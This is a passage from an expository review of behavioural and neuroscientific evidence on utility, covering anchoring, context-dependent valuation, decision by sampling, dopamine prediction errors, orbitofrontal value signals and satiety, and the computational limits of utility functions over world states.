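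The digits changed how students ranked the goods against money, but mostly not how they ranked the goods against each other. A student who would pay $56 for the keyboard prefers it to $30, while a student who would pay $16 prefers the $30. A change in the unit of utility, which is arbitrary anyway, could not have reversed that preference.

Later researchers have usually found smaller effects. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, cites a replication attempt by Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis that found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies, found a moderate effect overall, smaller than the early studies had reported. The threefold difference in the price of a keyboard therefore overstates how far anchors usually move people. But even a moderate effect is a problem for anyone who takes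 a single stated price as a measure of utility.

### Values learned in one pair and used in another

The experiments so far tell people what the options are. Sophie Bavard, Aldo Rustichini and Stefano Palminteri studied options whose worth people have to learn by trying them. In a 2021 paper they reported eight experiments with 800 participants, who repeatedly chose between two symbols and saw how many points they won. Four of the symbols worked like this:

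| Symbol | Partner | Chance of a prize | Prize | Average points | Average on a rescaled range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 75% | 10 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| B | A | 25% | 10 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| C | D | 75% | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| D | C | 25% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The experimenters then offered B against C, which participants had never seen together. B pays more than three times as much, but participants tended to choose C. The last column explains the mistake. It treats the best prize in each pair as 1 and the worst as 0, whatever their size in points. On this scale, C has a learned value of 0.75 and B only 0.25. (Neuroscientists have found that some brain cells rescale their responses in a similar way.)

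Rescaling helps because it makes the difference between C and D as easy to learn as the difference between A and B. The drawback appears only when someone meets a familiar option alongside different alternatives. *Outcome context dependence is not weird*, by Palminteri and colleagues, compared 561 people in 11 countries and found this dependence on context in every country. The same people's caution about lotteries described in words varied much more between countries.

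A realist about utility can answer that these participants always preferred more points to fewer. They had stored poor information about the symbols, like the rats that didn't know how good a food was until they ate it hungry, and would presumably have chosen B if someone had shown them the table. This is a fair defence of a stable utility for points, but it means that a different number guided their choices of symbols.

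### Decision by sampling

If people's valuations depend so much on what else they have seen, perhaps they don't store values at all. In 2006 the psychologists Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed a theory without stored values, called decision by sampling. In it, a person judges an amount by comparing it with a sample of other amounts, some in front of her and some from memory. For each comparison she registers only whether the amount is larger, smaller or the same, and the amount's value is the share of comparisons in which it is larger.

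Suppose a woman remembers ten recent payments of £3, £6, £9, £14, £18, £24, £31, £37, £52 and £75. £20 is larger than five of them, so it has a value of 0.5. By the same count, £40 has a value of 0.8, £60 has 0.9 and £80 has 1. The first £20 adds 0.5, the second adds 0.3, and the third and fourth add 0.1 each. Her values look like a curve of diminishing marginal utility because small payments are more common than large ones, although she has no such curve in her mind. If she spends the afternoon looking at house prices and then samples only those, £20 and £80 are both smaller than every price she samples, so for the moment the difference between them is worth nothing to her.

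The theory predicts that experimenters can change people's apparent utilities by changing the amounts they see. In 2015 Lukasz Walasek and Stewart reported that they had made loss aversion disappear, and even reverse, by varying the range of gains and losses on offer. Quentin André and Bart de Langhe replied that the groups had faced different gambles, and that the effect vanished when they compared only the gambles all the groups had seen. So it is still unclear how much of loss aversion comes from sampling. The theory also doesn't specify which amounts come to mind. Unless researchers can find that out independently, they could use the theory to explain almost any valuation by assuming the right sample.

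### The case against a common currency

Decision by sampling still lets someone compare unlike goods by their ranks. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that people always compare things in some particular respect, a "covering value", and have no general scale, such as utility or happiness, on which to compare everything they choose between.

Walasek and Brown give the example of a university choosing between two candidates for a job. The first has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The second has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. Walasek and Brown claim that we can't say whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching score, because there is no further scale, such as "academic quality", to which both contribute.

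Trade-offs are still possible within a single covering value. If being outgoing and being conscientious both make someone a better teacher, a lot of one can make up for a little less of the other. When two covering values matter at once, Walasek and Brown think that people have only two basic methods. They can decide by one value and ignore the other, or count the values on which each option wins. Counting can lead them in a circle. Suppose a committee member ranks three candidates like this:

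| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Ann | Bob | Cat |
| Teaching | Bob | Cat | Ann |
| Administration | Cat | Ann | Bob |

Ann beats Bob on research and administration, Bob beats Cat on research and teaching, and Cat beats Ann on teaching and administration. Someone who prefers whoever wins on more criteria will therefore prefer Ann to Bob, Bob to Cat, and Cat to Ann, and no utility function fits these preferences. Walasek and Brown connect this to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, which shows that every reasonable way of combining rankings runs into such problems in some cases. They suggest that the conflicts within one person are like those between voters.

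Walasek and Brown think preference reversals are no more puzzling than a thirsty person choosing a sorbet and a hungry one choosing fries. Someone who prefers one phone in one setting and another phone in the next may have switched from one covering value to another. Walasek and Brown expect the attraction effect to disappear if the experimenter tells people to care mainly about battery life. This is a thought experiment, however, and it doesn't cover Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets, because Walasek and Brown leave gambles out of their argument.

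They admit that it is hard to prove that something doesn't exist, so they argue that their view explains facts that would otherwise be surprising. For example, how much people will pay for pain relief depends heavily on how much money they have available. Marshall could have explained this without giving up a common scale, since money means less to people who have more of it. But by Rabin's reasoning, that explanation works only for large differences in wealth, so it can't explain why people pay more when an experimenter gives them a little extra cash.

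Reversals are weaker evidence against a common scale than against a stable one. Walasek and Brown say that a common currency would fix the rate at which people trade one attribute against another, but that is true only if the currency doesn't change. A person could weigh battery life against camera quality on a common scale today and use different weights tomorrow. To show that she has no common scale even at a single moment, researchers would have to find that she chooses like the car buyer who always puts safety before price. People who accept a longer commute for a big enough flat don't seem to choose that way.

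### Practised choosers and ordinary purchases

Most of these experiments put people in unfamiliar situations, and practice seems to remove some of the inconsistencies. In a 2003 paper, the economist John List described an experiment at a sports card fair. He gave each person one of two souvenirs at random and then offered to swap it for the other. If owning a souvenir made no difference to how much people liked it, about half would have swapped. Only about 23 per cent of ordinary visitors did, compared with about 45 per cent of professional dealers.

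Other effects seem more persistent. Ariely and colleagues found that experience with a good didn't weaken the anchoring effect, and in Ruggeri's replication, people who had heard of loss aversion chose much like people who hadn't. List's result also may not carry over to things the dealers want to keep, since they trade cards for a living and have reason to see a card they hold as something to sell.

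Ordinary shopping looks fairly consistent too. In 2011 Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum published an analysis of the food purchases of 494 households. About four fifths contradicted themselves at least once by Samuelson's standard, but the contradictions were mild. A trader who exploited them by buying and reselling the same goods could have taken only about 6 per cent of what the households spent. Walasek and Brown agree there is little evidence that incoherent choices make people poorer or unhappier, and suggest that in daily life it is usually clear which value matters.

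A household shops on different days, in different moods and with different offers on the shelves, so purchases that nearly fit one ranking are evidence of some stability across everyday contexts. But the evidence is weak, because two shopping trips can contradict each other only if the household could have afforded on each trip what it bought on the other and prices had changed in the right way. Receipts also don't show what the household would have bought if someone had described the same prices as losses, or had first asked about an irrelevant number.

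## Do value signals in the brain track levels or changes?

To study the brain activity behind choices, which purchase records don't capture, neuroscientists record how fast single neurons fire while a monkey or a rat chooses between drinks or foods. They then check whether the firing rises and falls with how much the animal values each one. Much of this work concerns dopamine neurons and orbitofrontal neurons. Dopamine neurons sit in the midbrain and release the chemical dopamine across much of the brain. Orbitofrontal neurons are in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe just above the eyes.

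A neuron that signals a level should respond to a good the same way whatever the animal expected or could have had instead, while the response of a neuron that signals a change should depend on the starting point.

### The reward minus the expectation

A reward prediction error is the reward an animal receives minus the reward it expected. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) describes how dopamine neurons respond to such errors. They fire a short burst when a reward is better than expected, fire less than usual when it is worse, and don't respond when it is as expected. The same drink can cause a burst in an animal that expected little and a dip in one that expected a lot.

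Theories of learning use the error to correct the expectation:

new expectation = old expectation + α × error

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the animal learns. Suppose α is ½ and a light always comes before 8 drops of juice.

| Trial | Expected | Received | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 8 | 1 |

The juice stays the same, but the error shrinks towards zero. Dopamine neurons behave much like this. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* (Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer, 2017) reports that the neurons respond strongly to the juice early in training. Later they respond to the light, which the animal can't predict, and hardly at all to the juice. If a second signal regularly comes before the light, the response moves to that signal.

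Jeffrey's desirability has the same structure, since it is the utility of an outcome minus the utility the agent expected. In the earlier example, two glasses of water were good news on Monday and a slight disappointment on Tuesday, when the woman expected more. If her dopamine neurons tracked desirability, the same two glasses would cause a burst on Monday and a dip on Tuesday.

Schultz thinks that this mechanism drives animals towards the best rewards they can get. A better reward raises the expectation, so the animal then needs a still better one to get the same burst. He adds that it may also cause "restlessness and greed". But an animal can still want a reward that no longer surprises it. A thirsty monkey goes on drinking juice that it fully expects, even though the error is zero.

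A signal of changes also does not rule out levels elsewhere in the brain. To work out an error, the brain must already have an expectation to subtract. An animal can build up this stored level from errors alone. In the table, the expectation after four trials is 7.5, half the sum of the four errors.

*Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (Rolls, 2023) describes orbitofrontal neurons that seem to carry such an expectation. They keep responding to a sign of reward even when the reward is expected.

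### Equal surprises at three points on a curve

A prediction error could be a difference in millilitres of juice or a difference in utility. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) tested which difference dopamine neurons respond to.

The researchers first used the bisection method to measure the utility of juice for two monkeys, in amounts from 0.1 to 1.2 ml. On one day, for example, a monkey valued a certain 0.76 ml as much as a gamble with equal chances of 0.1 and 1.2 ml, which pays 0.65 ml on average. Both monkeys liked risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when the amounts were large, so their utility curves were S-shaped, with marginal utility first rising and then falling.

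The curves also predicted the monkeys' certainty equivalents for 12 gambles that Stauffer and colleagues hadn't used to draw those curves. In a separate test with amounts from 0 to 0.5 ml, the researchers found only the lower, upward-bending part of the S. If the monkeys had simply rescaled their valuations to fit the amounts on offer, the smaller range should have produced a complete S.

Stauffer and colleagues then recorded from 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received gambles without choosing between them. (When an animal has a choice, it is unclear which option sets its expectation.) Each of the three gambles had two equally likely prizes 0.3 ml apart, so the larger prize was always 0.15 ml more than the average. A monkey learned it had won the larger prize when the juice kept flowing past the point where the smaller prize would have stopped.

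The utilities in this table are invented, but they follow a curve of the same general shape. The last column gives the real results as effect sizes, which compare the neurons' response with their baseline activity.

| Gamble (ml) | Surprise in ml | Utility of larger prize | Average utility of gamble | Surprise in utility | Measured effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.7 |
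| 0.5 or 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.6 |

The neurons responded most to 0.8 ml, in the middle of the range, where the utility curve is steepest. The average over all the neurons showed this pattern in both monkeys, and 27 of the 83 neurons also showed it individually. They would have responded most to 1.2 ml, the best prize, if they signalled the level of utility, and equally to all three prizes if they signalled surprise in millilitres.

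In another test, Stauffer and colleagues gave the monkeys 12 different amounts of juice at random moments and recorded from 37 more dopamine neurons. Since the monkeys expected almost nothing at any given moment, the whole utility of each drink came as a surprise. The responses rose with the amount of juice along nearly the same S-shaped curve as the monkeys' choices. This test alone can't show whether dopamine neurons signal levels or changes, because a change from zero is the same size as the level itself.

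This second test also helps with the problem of Anna and Bert, whose answers about gambles gave the same curve although only hers showed how much money was worth to her. If the monkeys were like Bert, with a curve that showed only how they felt about risk, we would expect their neurons' responses to the juice itself to rise in a straight line. The responses followed the curve instead, which is some evidence that it partly describes how much the juice was worth to the monkeys. This isn't conclusive, because firing rates can rise unevenly for other reasons. For example, neurons have a maximum firing rate, which could explain why the curve flattens at the top, though not why it starts off shallow.

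### What the change is measured from

The result covers only good surprises. When a monkey received the smaller prize, the average response across the neurons didn't depend reliably on which gamble the prize came from, although 14 individual neurons did show the expected pattern. Stauffer and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that dopamine neurons normally fire so slowly that they have little room to slow down, and the range of their dips is only about a fifth of the range of their bursts. The second is that the monkeys may have treated the smaller prize as a loss. If losses have a steeper curve than gains, as in prospect theory, the researchers used the wrong curve to predict the dips.

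We also learn little about satiation from the neurons. The monkeys' choices between gambles and sure amounts didn't reliably depend on how much juice they had already drunk that day, although the marginal utility of a drink should fall as a monkey drinks more. Their utility curve seems to have started afresh on every trial, like a curve for income rather than wealth. Stauffer and colleagues therefore measured changes from what a monkey expected on one trial, not additions to a growing stock of juice.

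Dopamine neurons probably do not choose between options either. When an animal makes a choice, these neurons respond to the value of the option it has chosen, so Alikaya and colleagues conclude that they probably teach other parts of the brain how good things are. In an experiment they describe, researchers made the dopamine neurons on one side of a monkey's brain sensitive to light. The monkey saw two pictures that led to the same juice, but the researchers paired one of them with light shone on these neurons through an optical fibre. The monkey learned to prefer that picture. When the fibre was on the untreated side, it chose the two pictures about equally often.

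One test for a real quantity behind choice was that changing it should change what people choose. Dopamine passes this test, but only through learning. The light changed what the monkey chose later, after the monkey had learned to associate a picture with the extra dopamine burst.

Stauffer and colleagues gave a learning program the dopamine responses they had recorded in monkeys for various amounts of juice. The program learned a higher value for an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml than for an even chance of 0.5 or 0.8 ml, although both average 0.65 ml. The monkeys also preferred the riskier gamble. Dopamine signals could therefore train an animal to choose as if it had a utility curve, but Stauffer and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show that the curve originates in dopamine neurons.

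### How drinking changes the value of a drink

To see satiation in the brain, researchers have to record from the same neuron before and after an animal drinks. Rolls describes one such experiment, which he and his colleagues published in 1989. They fed a monkey sugar solution, 50 ml at a time, until it refused more. At the start, a neuron in its orbitofrontal cortex responded strongly to the taste of the sugar. The response weakened with each helping and had disappeared by the time the monkey refused. But the neuron still responded to blackcurrant juice almost as strongly as before, and the monkey still accepted it.

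Rolls reports that neurons in the monkey's primary taste cortex, which sends taste information to the orbitofrontal cortex, respond to a food the same way whether the monkey is hungry or full. The brain therefore seems to process a food's taste before it works out how good the food is at the moment.

These neurons behave as marginal utility theory predicts. Their response to a mouthful depends on what the animal has already drunk, and falls to zero at satiation. This pattern also fits the homeostatic model, in which the same drink brings less reward as the body gets closer to its set point. However, the model would need separate set points for different nutrients or flavours to explain why the monkey still liked blackcurrant.

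Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, measured how much value a drink loses as a monkey has more of it. This is difficult with single drinks, because a monkey that has had enough of one may take the other every time. So the researchers offered two monkeys a choice between bundles, each containing amounts of the same two drinks. A monkey that had tired of one drink could still find a bundle containing it attractive if the bundle had more of the other.

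In one test, the first bundle held 0.6 ml of blackcurrant juice and no grape juice. The second held 0.3 ml of grape juice and an amount of blackcurrant that the researchers varied. At first, a monkey was indifferent between the two when the second bundle contained 0.1 ml of blackcurrant, so the 0.3 ml of grape juice was worth as much to it as the missing 0.5 ml of blackcurrant. As the monkey drank more of both juices, it needed more blackcurrant in the second bundle to stay indifferent. If it needed 0.4 ml, for example, the grape juice would be worth only 0.2 ml of blackcurrant.

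The researchers drew indifference curves, which join all the bundles that a monkey finds equally good. They put grape juice on the horizontal axis and blackcurrant on the vertical one. The slope is then Hicks and Allen's marginal rate of substitution, which is how much blackcurrant the monkey would give up for a little more grape juice. Over 74,659 choices with several pairs of drinks, the curves usually became flatter as the monkeys drank, so grape juice, water and most of the other drinks lost value compared with blackcurrant. The exception was peach juice, which lost less value than blackcurrant.

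All the curves still sloped downwards, so the monkeys hadn't reached satiation. An extra drop of grape juice was worth less to them than before, but it was still worth something. One monkey's licking provided independent evidence that grape juice had lost value. It licked less and less while waiting for grape juice, but nearly as much as before while waiting for blackcurrant.

Pastor-Bernier and colleagues found 98 orbitofrontal neurons whose responses varied with the value of the bundle the monkey chose, and 82 of them changed their responses as the monkeys drank. One neuron's peak response to the largest amount of grape juice fell by 75 per cent, from 15.2 to 3.8 impulses a second, and it no longer responded differently to large and small amounts. Its peak response to the largest amount of blackcurrant fell by only 29 per cent.

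The changes in the neurons also matched the changes in choice quite closely. In trials where one bundle was empty, the weights that best described the monkey's choices implied that a millilitre of blackcurrant counted for about 0.8 times as much as a millilitre of grape juice before satiety and about 2.1 times as much afterwards. The corresponding figures for the neurons were about 0.7 and 1.9.

Not every neuron followed this pattern. Of the 55 neurons that had responded more strongly to better bundles in such trials, 31 responded more weakly as the monkeys drank, but 21 responded more strongly. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues admit that some of the changes they saw are hard to reconcile with a value signal.

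### Relative value

Pastor-Bernier and colleagues state that the method measures only how much value a drink has lost relative to the other drink in the bundle, not its absolute loss. The invented values per millilitre below show why.

| | Grape | Blackcurrant | 0.3 ml of grape is as good as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before drinking | 10 | 6 | 0.5 ml of blackcurrant |
| After, if only grape loses value | 4 | 6 | 0.2 ml of blackcurrant |
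| After, if both lose value | 2 | 3 | 0.2 ml of blackcurrant |

A monkey would make the same choices between bundles in the last two cases, even though everything on offer is worth half as much to it in the last one. All choice data have a version of this problem, because they can't determine the unit or the zero of utility.

The neurons might help here, because researchers can compare their firing rates before and after drinking without comparing one drink with another. Their responses to blackcurrant became weaker too. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues suggest that the monkeys were becoming sated in general as well as tiring of particular drinks. If so, the recordings contain information about the level of value that the choices don't. But researchers can't tell from a firing rate alone how much utility one impulse represents. The monkeys may also have become less alert as they drank, which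 could have weakened the responses without changing what the drinks were worth.

The value of one more drink to the monkey is a marginal utility, so even a perfect record of these values would not give the total utility of the animal's condition. Dopamine neurons compare this value with what the monkey expected, so their signal does not measure how well off it is overall either.

### Neurons that ignore the alternative

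A person with stable utilities would value tea equally whether the alternative was coffee or milk. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad had monkeys choose between different amounts of two juices, and found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex that responded to value. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, sort the neurons from such experiments into three groups. One group responds to the value of one of the juices on offer, another to the value of the juice the monkey chooses, and the third to which juice it chooses.

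In 2008 Padoa-Schioppa and Assad added a third juice and offered the three in pairs. For most neurons, the response to a given amount of juice A was the same whether the other juice was B or C. We would expect this if the brain assigned each good a number and then compared the numbers. This stable response also helps explain why choices are transitive.

Such neurons might record value without influencing choices. To test this, Padoa-Schioppa's group passed weak electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys while the monkeys looked at two offers, one after the other. In the earlier of two studies, the current changed how much the monkeys seemed to value the offers and so biased their choices. At the highest current, 125 microamperes, the monkeys also chose less consistently, but a current that strong could have affected other parts of the brain.

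Ballesta and colleagues therefore used much weaker currents, of 5 to 15 microamperes. The monkeys chose less consistently when the current was applied during the second offer, but it made no clear difference to their consistency when applied during the first. Even with the current on during the second offer, they were willing on average to trade the two juices at the same rate as before. The monkeys couldn't compare the offers until they had seen both, so the current seems to have disrupted the comparison. They didn't respond more slowly, fail more trials or fall back on always choosing the same side, which makes it less likely that they had just lost interest.

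This is good evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex helps monkeys choose between juices. It is weaker evidence that the brain uses a single scale for everything, because the current affected many neurons of different kinds and the monkeys chose only between drinks.

### Neurons that adjust to what is on offer

Other experiments have found that the response to a reward does depend on what else is available. In 1999, Léon Tremblay and Schultz found orbitofrontal neurons whose response to a food depended on how much the monkey liked it compared with the other food in the same block of trials. A neuron could respond to a food when it was the better of the two, and stop responding when it was paired with one the monkey liked more.

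These findings may be compatible with those from 2008. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad mixed all their pairs of juices together, so the range of values on offer stayed the same throughout a session, whereas in the 1999 study it changed from one block to the next. In 2009 Padoa-Schioppa reported that orbitofrontal neurons show range adaptation, meaning they rescale their responses to fit the range of values recently on offer. For example, a neuron's response might rise from 0 to 20 impulses a second over whatever range of values the juice has.

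| | Offers from 0 to 4 drops | Offers from 0 to 10 drops |
|---|---|---|
| Response to 2 drops | 10 | 4 |
| Response to 4 drops | 20 | 8 |
| Drops represented by 5 impulses | 1 | 2.5 |

Rescaling helps because a neuron can fire only so fast. If its range of firing rates always had to cover up to 10 drops, it would distinguish poorly between 1 drop and 2 in a session that offered at most 4. But rescaling also means that 8 impulses a second no longer stand for a fixed amount of value.

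The neurons for each juice adapt to the range of that juice. If all the neurons rescaled together instead, only the unit of utility would change, and that unit is arbitrary anyway. Separate rescaling can distort comparisons between juices. Suppose the monkey likes two juices equally, and one comes in amounts of up to 4 drops and the other in amounts of up to 10. Four drops of the first would produce 20 impulses a second, while 8 drops of the second would produce only 16. A monkey that compared firing rates would choose the smaller drink. The people in Bavard's experiments made a similar mistake with their symbols.

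To choose well, the brain must therefore correct for the range somewhere. The earlier stimulation study contains a hint that it does. If a current adds 5 impulses a second to the neurons for both juices, and the brain corrects for the range, the extra impulses should count as 1 drop of the first juice and 2.5 drops of the second. The current should then make monkeys favour the juice with the wider range, and it did. On this account, the firing rate represents an offer's value only together with the range, which other parts of the brain use to interpret the rate.

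Dopamine neurons can adapt too. In 2005 Philippe Tobler, Christopher Fiorillo and Schultz found that these neurons responded about equally to the larger of two possible prizes, whether the prizes were close in size or far apart. The dopamine neurons that Stauffer and colleagues recorded didn't adapt to each gamble in this way, since they responded differently to the three larger prizes. Stauffer and colleagues suggest that the wider range of rewards and more demanding variation in their experiment may explain the difference.

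Yamada, Louie and colleagues (2018), in *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex*, found a more direct effect of the alternative. Two monkeys chose between a sure amount of water and a 50 per cent chance of another amount. While the monkeys looked at the options, 28 of the 101 neurons responded more when one option became better and less when the other did. The formula that best described these neurons was

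R = Rmax × (β + EV₁) ÷ (σ + EV₁ + EV₂)

where R is the firing rate, EV₁ is the average amount of water from the option that excites the neuron, and EV₂ is the average amount from the other. The remaining terms are constants that differ between neurons. Typical values were about 20 impulses a second for Rmax, 80 microlitres for β and 90 for σ.

With those values, an option worth 120 microlitres produces about 15 impulses a second when the alternative is worth 60, but only about 9 when the alternative is worth 240. So the response to a given amount of water depends on the alternative. The monkey's preference within a pair stays the same, because both options have the same divisor and the better one still produces the stronger response.

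The formula explained about 40 per cent of the variation in the neurons' average responses, more than the range adaptation formula did. It worked poorly when the monkeys had to take one option because the other would bring them nothing. Yamada and colleagues recorded only from the medial orbitofrontal cortex, the part nearest the middle of the brain, so neurons elsewhere in the orbitofrontal cortex may still respond to an option's value regardless of the alternative, as Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found.

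### Value and context in the human brain

Researchers can rarely record directly from a human brain, but in *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making*, Shih, Yu and colleagues (2023) recorded from 20 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains. The patients looked at pictures of snacks and stated the most they would pay for each, from 0 to 200 New Taiwan dollars, in an auction designed to make honest bids the best strategy.

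The patients tended to bid more for a snack after bidding a lot for the previous one, even though the order was random. Most of the 35 healthy people who did the same task did too. This resembles the effect of the Social Security digits, except that here the earlier number was the patients' own valuation of another snack.

At some recording sites in the orbitofrontal cortex, fast electrical activity rose with the value of the snack on the screen. At others, activity depended on the value of the previous snack. Only a few sites showed both effects. The brain may therefore keep separate signals for the current good and its context, and combine them when the person makes a bid. If so, the bids could shift with context even if the signal for the snack stayed fairly stable. But each electrode picked up the activity of many neurons, so the experiment can't show whether single neurons keep the two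 signals separate. Shih and colleagues also didn't test whether the value signal for the same snack stays the same from one day to the next.

### Choosing without the signal

If a brain region held the only common scale for comparing goods, switching it off should make it hard for an animal to choose sensibly between them. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, tested this in six rats. The rats chose between different numbers of food pellets in flavours such as banana, bacon and chocolate, and their preferences were transitive and stable across sessions. The researchers had made neurons in the medial orbitofrontal cortex sensitive to light so that a laser could silence them while a rat was choosing.

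The laser made no difference to the rats' choices between flavours. On average they found about 1.65 pellets of one flavour as good as one of the other, whether the laser was on or off, and they chose just as consistently. The experiment could have detected a change of about a tenth in this ratio. The laser did affect the same rats in another task, where they had to work harder for each successive reward, so it was probably silencing the neurons as intended. The group had already got the same result with the lateral orbitofrontal cortex.

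Gardner and colleagues conclude that several overlapping brain circuits can support this kind of choice. A common scale could still exist, as long as it doesn't depend on a single brain area. The evidence from other animals is also mixed. Ballesta and colleagues cite a study in which mice with an inactivated orbitofrontal cortex chose much less consistently, tending to repeat their last choice or keep licking on one side. The results may differ because Gardner's rats had practised for weeks and no longer needed to work out which pellets they preferred.

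With practice, an action can stop depending on the value of its reward. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025), an animal that is still learning to press a lever for food will stop pressing once it has eaten its fill. After pressing becomes a habit, the sight of the lever is enough to trigger it, regardless of the food's current value to the animal.

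In 2021 the neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv went further and argued that the brain may not normally choose using economic value, meaning a number on a single scale that shows how good an option is and how much better it is than others. They propose that animals could instead learn directly what to do in each situation. A rat might learn to touch the banana symbol whenever the other symbol is bacon, because this has turned out well before, without assigning a number to bananas. Even without such numbers, many neurons would respond more strongly to better options, since animals pay more attention to good things and are more excited by them.

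Their argument shows why a correlation between firing rates and value isn't enough. The stimulation experiments are harder for them to explain, because the current biased choices according to the range of the juices, so it must have affected something that varies by degrees. But a graded tendency to choose one juice over another might respond in the same way.

To compute a prediction error in units of utility, the brain needs an expectation in the same units, so some part of it must represent how good a gamble is before the prize arrives. Stauffer and colleagues found that dopamine neurons' responses to the pictures announcing the gambles varied with expected utility. Hayden and Niv could accept this and reply that the brain uses such a number for learning but chooses by some other means.

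New pairings of familiar goods would provide a better test. An animal with a value for each good could choose between them at once, whereas one that had only learned what to do with familiar pairs would have no basis for choosing. Stauffer's utility curves did predict certainty equivalents for gambles that hadn't been used to draw the curves, but the researchers measured these equivalents over repeated choices, so the monkeys could have learned during the test.

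The goods would also have to be less alike than two juices. Walasek and Brown, who deny that people have a common scale, could accept all the results of the monkey experiments and say that the monkeys compared drinks in a single respect, such as how refreshing they were. Brain scans cover a wider range of goods. Rolls cites studies in which pleasant smells, flavours, touch, money and beautiful faces all activated people's medial orbitofrontal cortex, and reports that the activity increased with how pleasant they found the experience. But a scanner measures the combined activity of a very large number of neurons, so two rewards can activate the same area even if separate groups of neurons respond to them and nothing in the brain compares the two.

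## Could a brain hold a utility function over whole states of the world?

Most of the single-neuron recordings involved choices between two drinks. But a utility function over world states would need a number for every way the world might be, taking into account the person's own health, her brother's health, the weather and everything else that matters to her.

### Counting states

Suppose only 30 yes-or-no features of the world matter to her, such as whether she has water or whether her brother is well. Each feature doubles the number of possible states, so 30 features allow 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824. With 37 features, there are more states than neurons in a human brain (about 86 billion). With 300, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

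Even a small task can involve this many states. *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) describes a hypothetical investor who watches ten securities for 30 periods. If each security gives a good or a bad signal in every period, the investor sees 300 signals, with 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations.

A brain couldn't store a table with an entry for each of these states, but it might hold the utility function as a rule that works out the utility of a state when the person needs it. A pocket calculator uses a rule in this way to multiply any two ten-digit numbers. There are nearly 10²⁰ such pairs, and the calculator stores none of the answers.

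Bossaerts and colleagues raise the same problem for preferences. A shopper can form 1,024 baskets from ten goods, which makes 523,776 pairs to compare, and a typical American supermarket stocks over 40,000 items. They doubt that anyone stores rankings this large, and ask why anyone would rank options she will never choose. But a shopper with a rule for comparing baskets can compare any two without storing or working out the whole ranking.

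The rule must be short enough to fit in a brain, though, and this excludes most possible utility functions. Suppose each of the 2³⁰ states is either good or bad, with no pattern to which is which. Then to specify the function, you have to list the value of every state, which takes over a billion yes-or-no answers. With 300 features, it would take more answers than there are atoms in the observable universe. A person can have a utility function over that many states only if it follows a pattern.

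### When utilities add up

The simplest pattern is addition. Each feature gets a weight, and the utility of a state is the sum of the weights of its features. With thirty features, a brain would need to store thirty weights instead of a billion separate numbers.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone choosing between two flats. A small central flat scores +2 for location, −1 for size and −3 for cost, a total of −2. A larger suburban flat scores −2, +3 and −1, a total of 0, so she prefers it. Adding scores this way works only if she doesn't count the same advantage more than once. If she also gives the central flat a point for the short commute and a point for getting up later, and takes two points off the suburban flat for the opposite reasons, the totals become 0 and −2, and the central flat scores higher.

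Addition fails when the worth of one good depends on another. Suppose that, to a woman who lives by a lake, a boat without oars is worth 1, because her children can play in it. Oars without a boat are worth 0, and a boat with oars is worth 10. Adding the separate values gives only 1 for the pair. We can correct this with an extra weight of 9 for having both. Thirty features form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so a rule with a weight for every feature, pair and group of three would need 4,525 numbers. That is many more than the 30 that addition needs, but a brain could store them.

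In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that, under some technical conditions, a consistent ranking of options with at least three attributes fits an additive utility function if and only if attributes that two options share never affect which of them the person prefers. The notes describe someone who breaks this condition. When both flats cost £500, she prefers 50 square metres in the centre to 40 at the beach, but when both cost £400, she prefers the one at the beach. No additive function can fit these preferences, because an equal cost adds the same amount to each flat's utility.

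According to the notes, such a failure may only show that we have chosen the wrong attributes. Perhaps the woman by the lake really wants to go rowing, which is worth 9, and to give her children somewhere to play, which is worth 1. Addition then works again, but applying the rule now requires working out from a description of the world whether she can go rowing, which can be much harder than adding up the weights.

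### Experiences or the world itself

The inputs to a utility function might be the agent's own experiences or facts about the world, including facts she never learns. Suppose a woman's son works abroad, and her utilities are as follows.

| | She believes he is safe | She believes he is in danger |
|---|---|---|
| He is safe | 10 | 6 |
| He is in danger | 1 | 0 |

Someone offers to rescue her son, but if she accepts, she will then forget the offer and receive forged letters saying he is still in danger. If she refuses, he will stay in danger and she will receive forged letters saying he is safe. She accepts, because accepting has a utility of 6 and refusing has a utility of 1. If her utility depended only on her experiences, the two rows would be identical and she would refuse.

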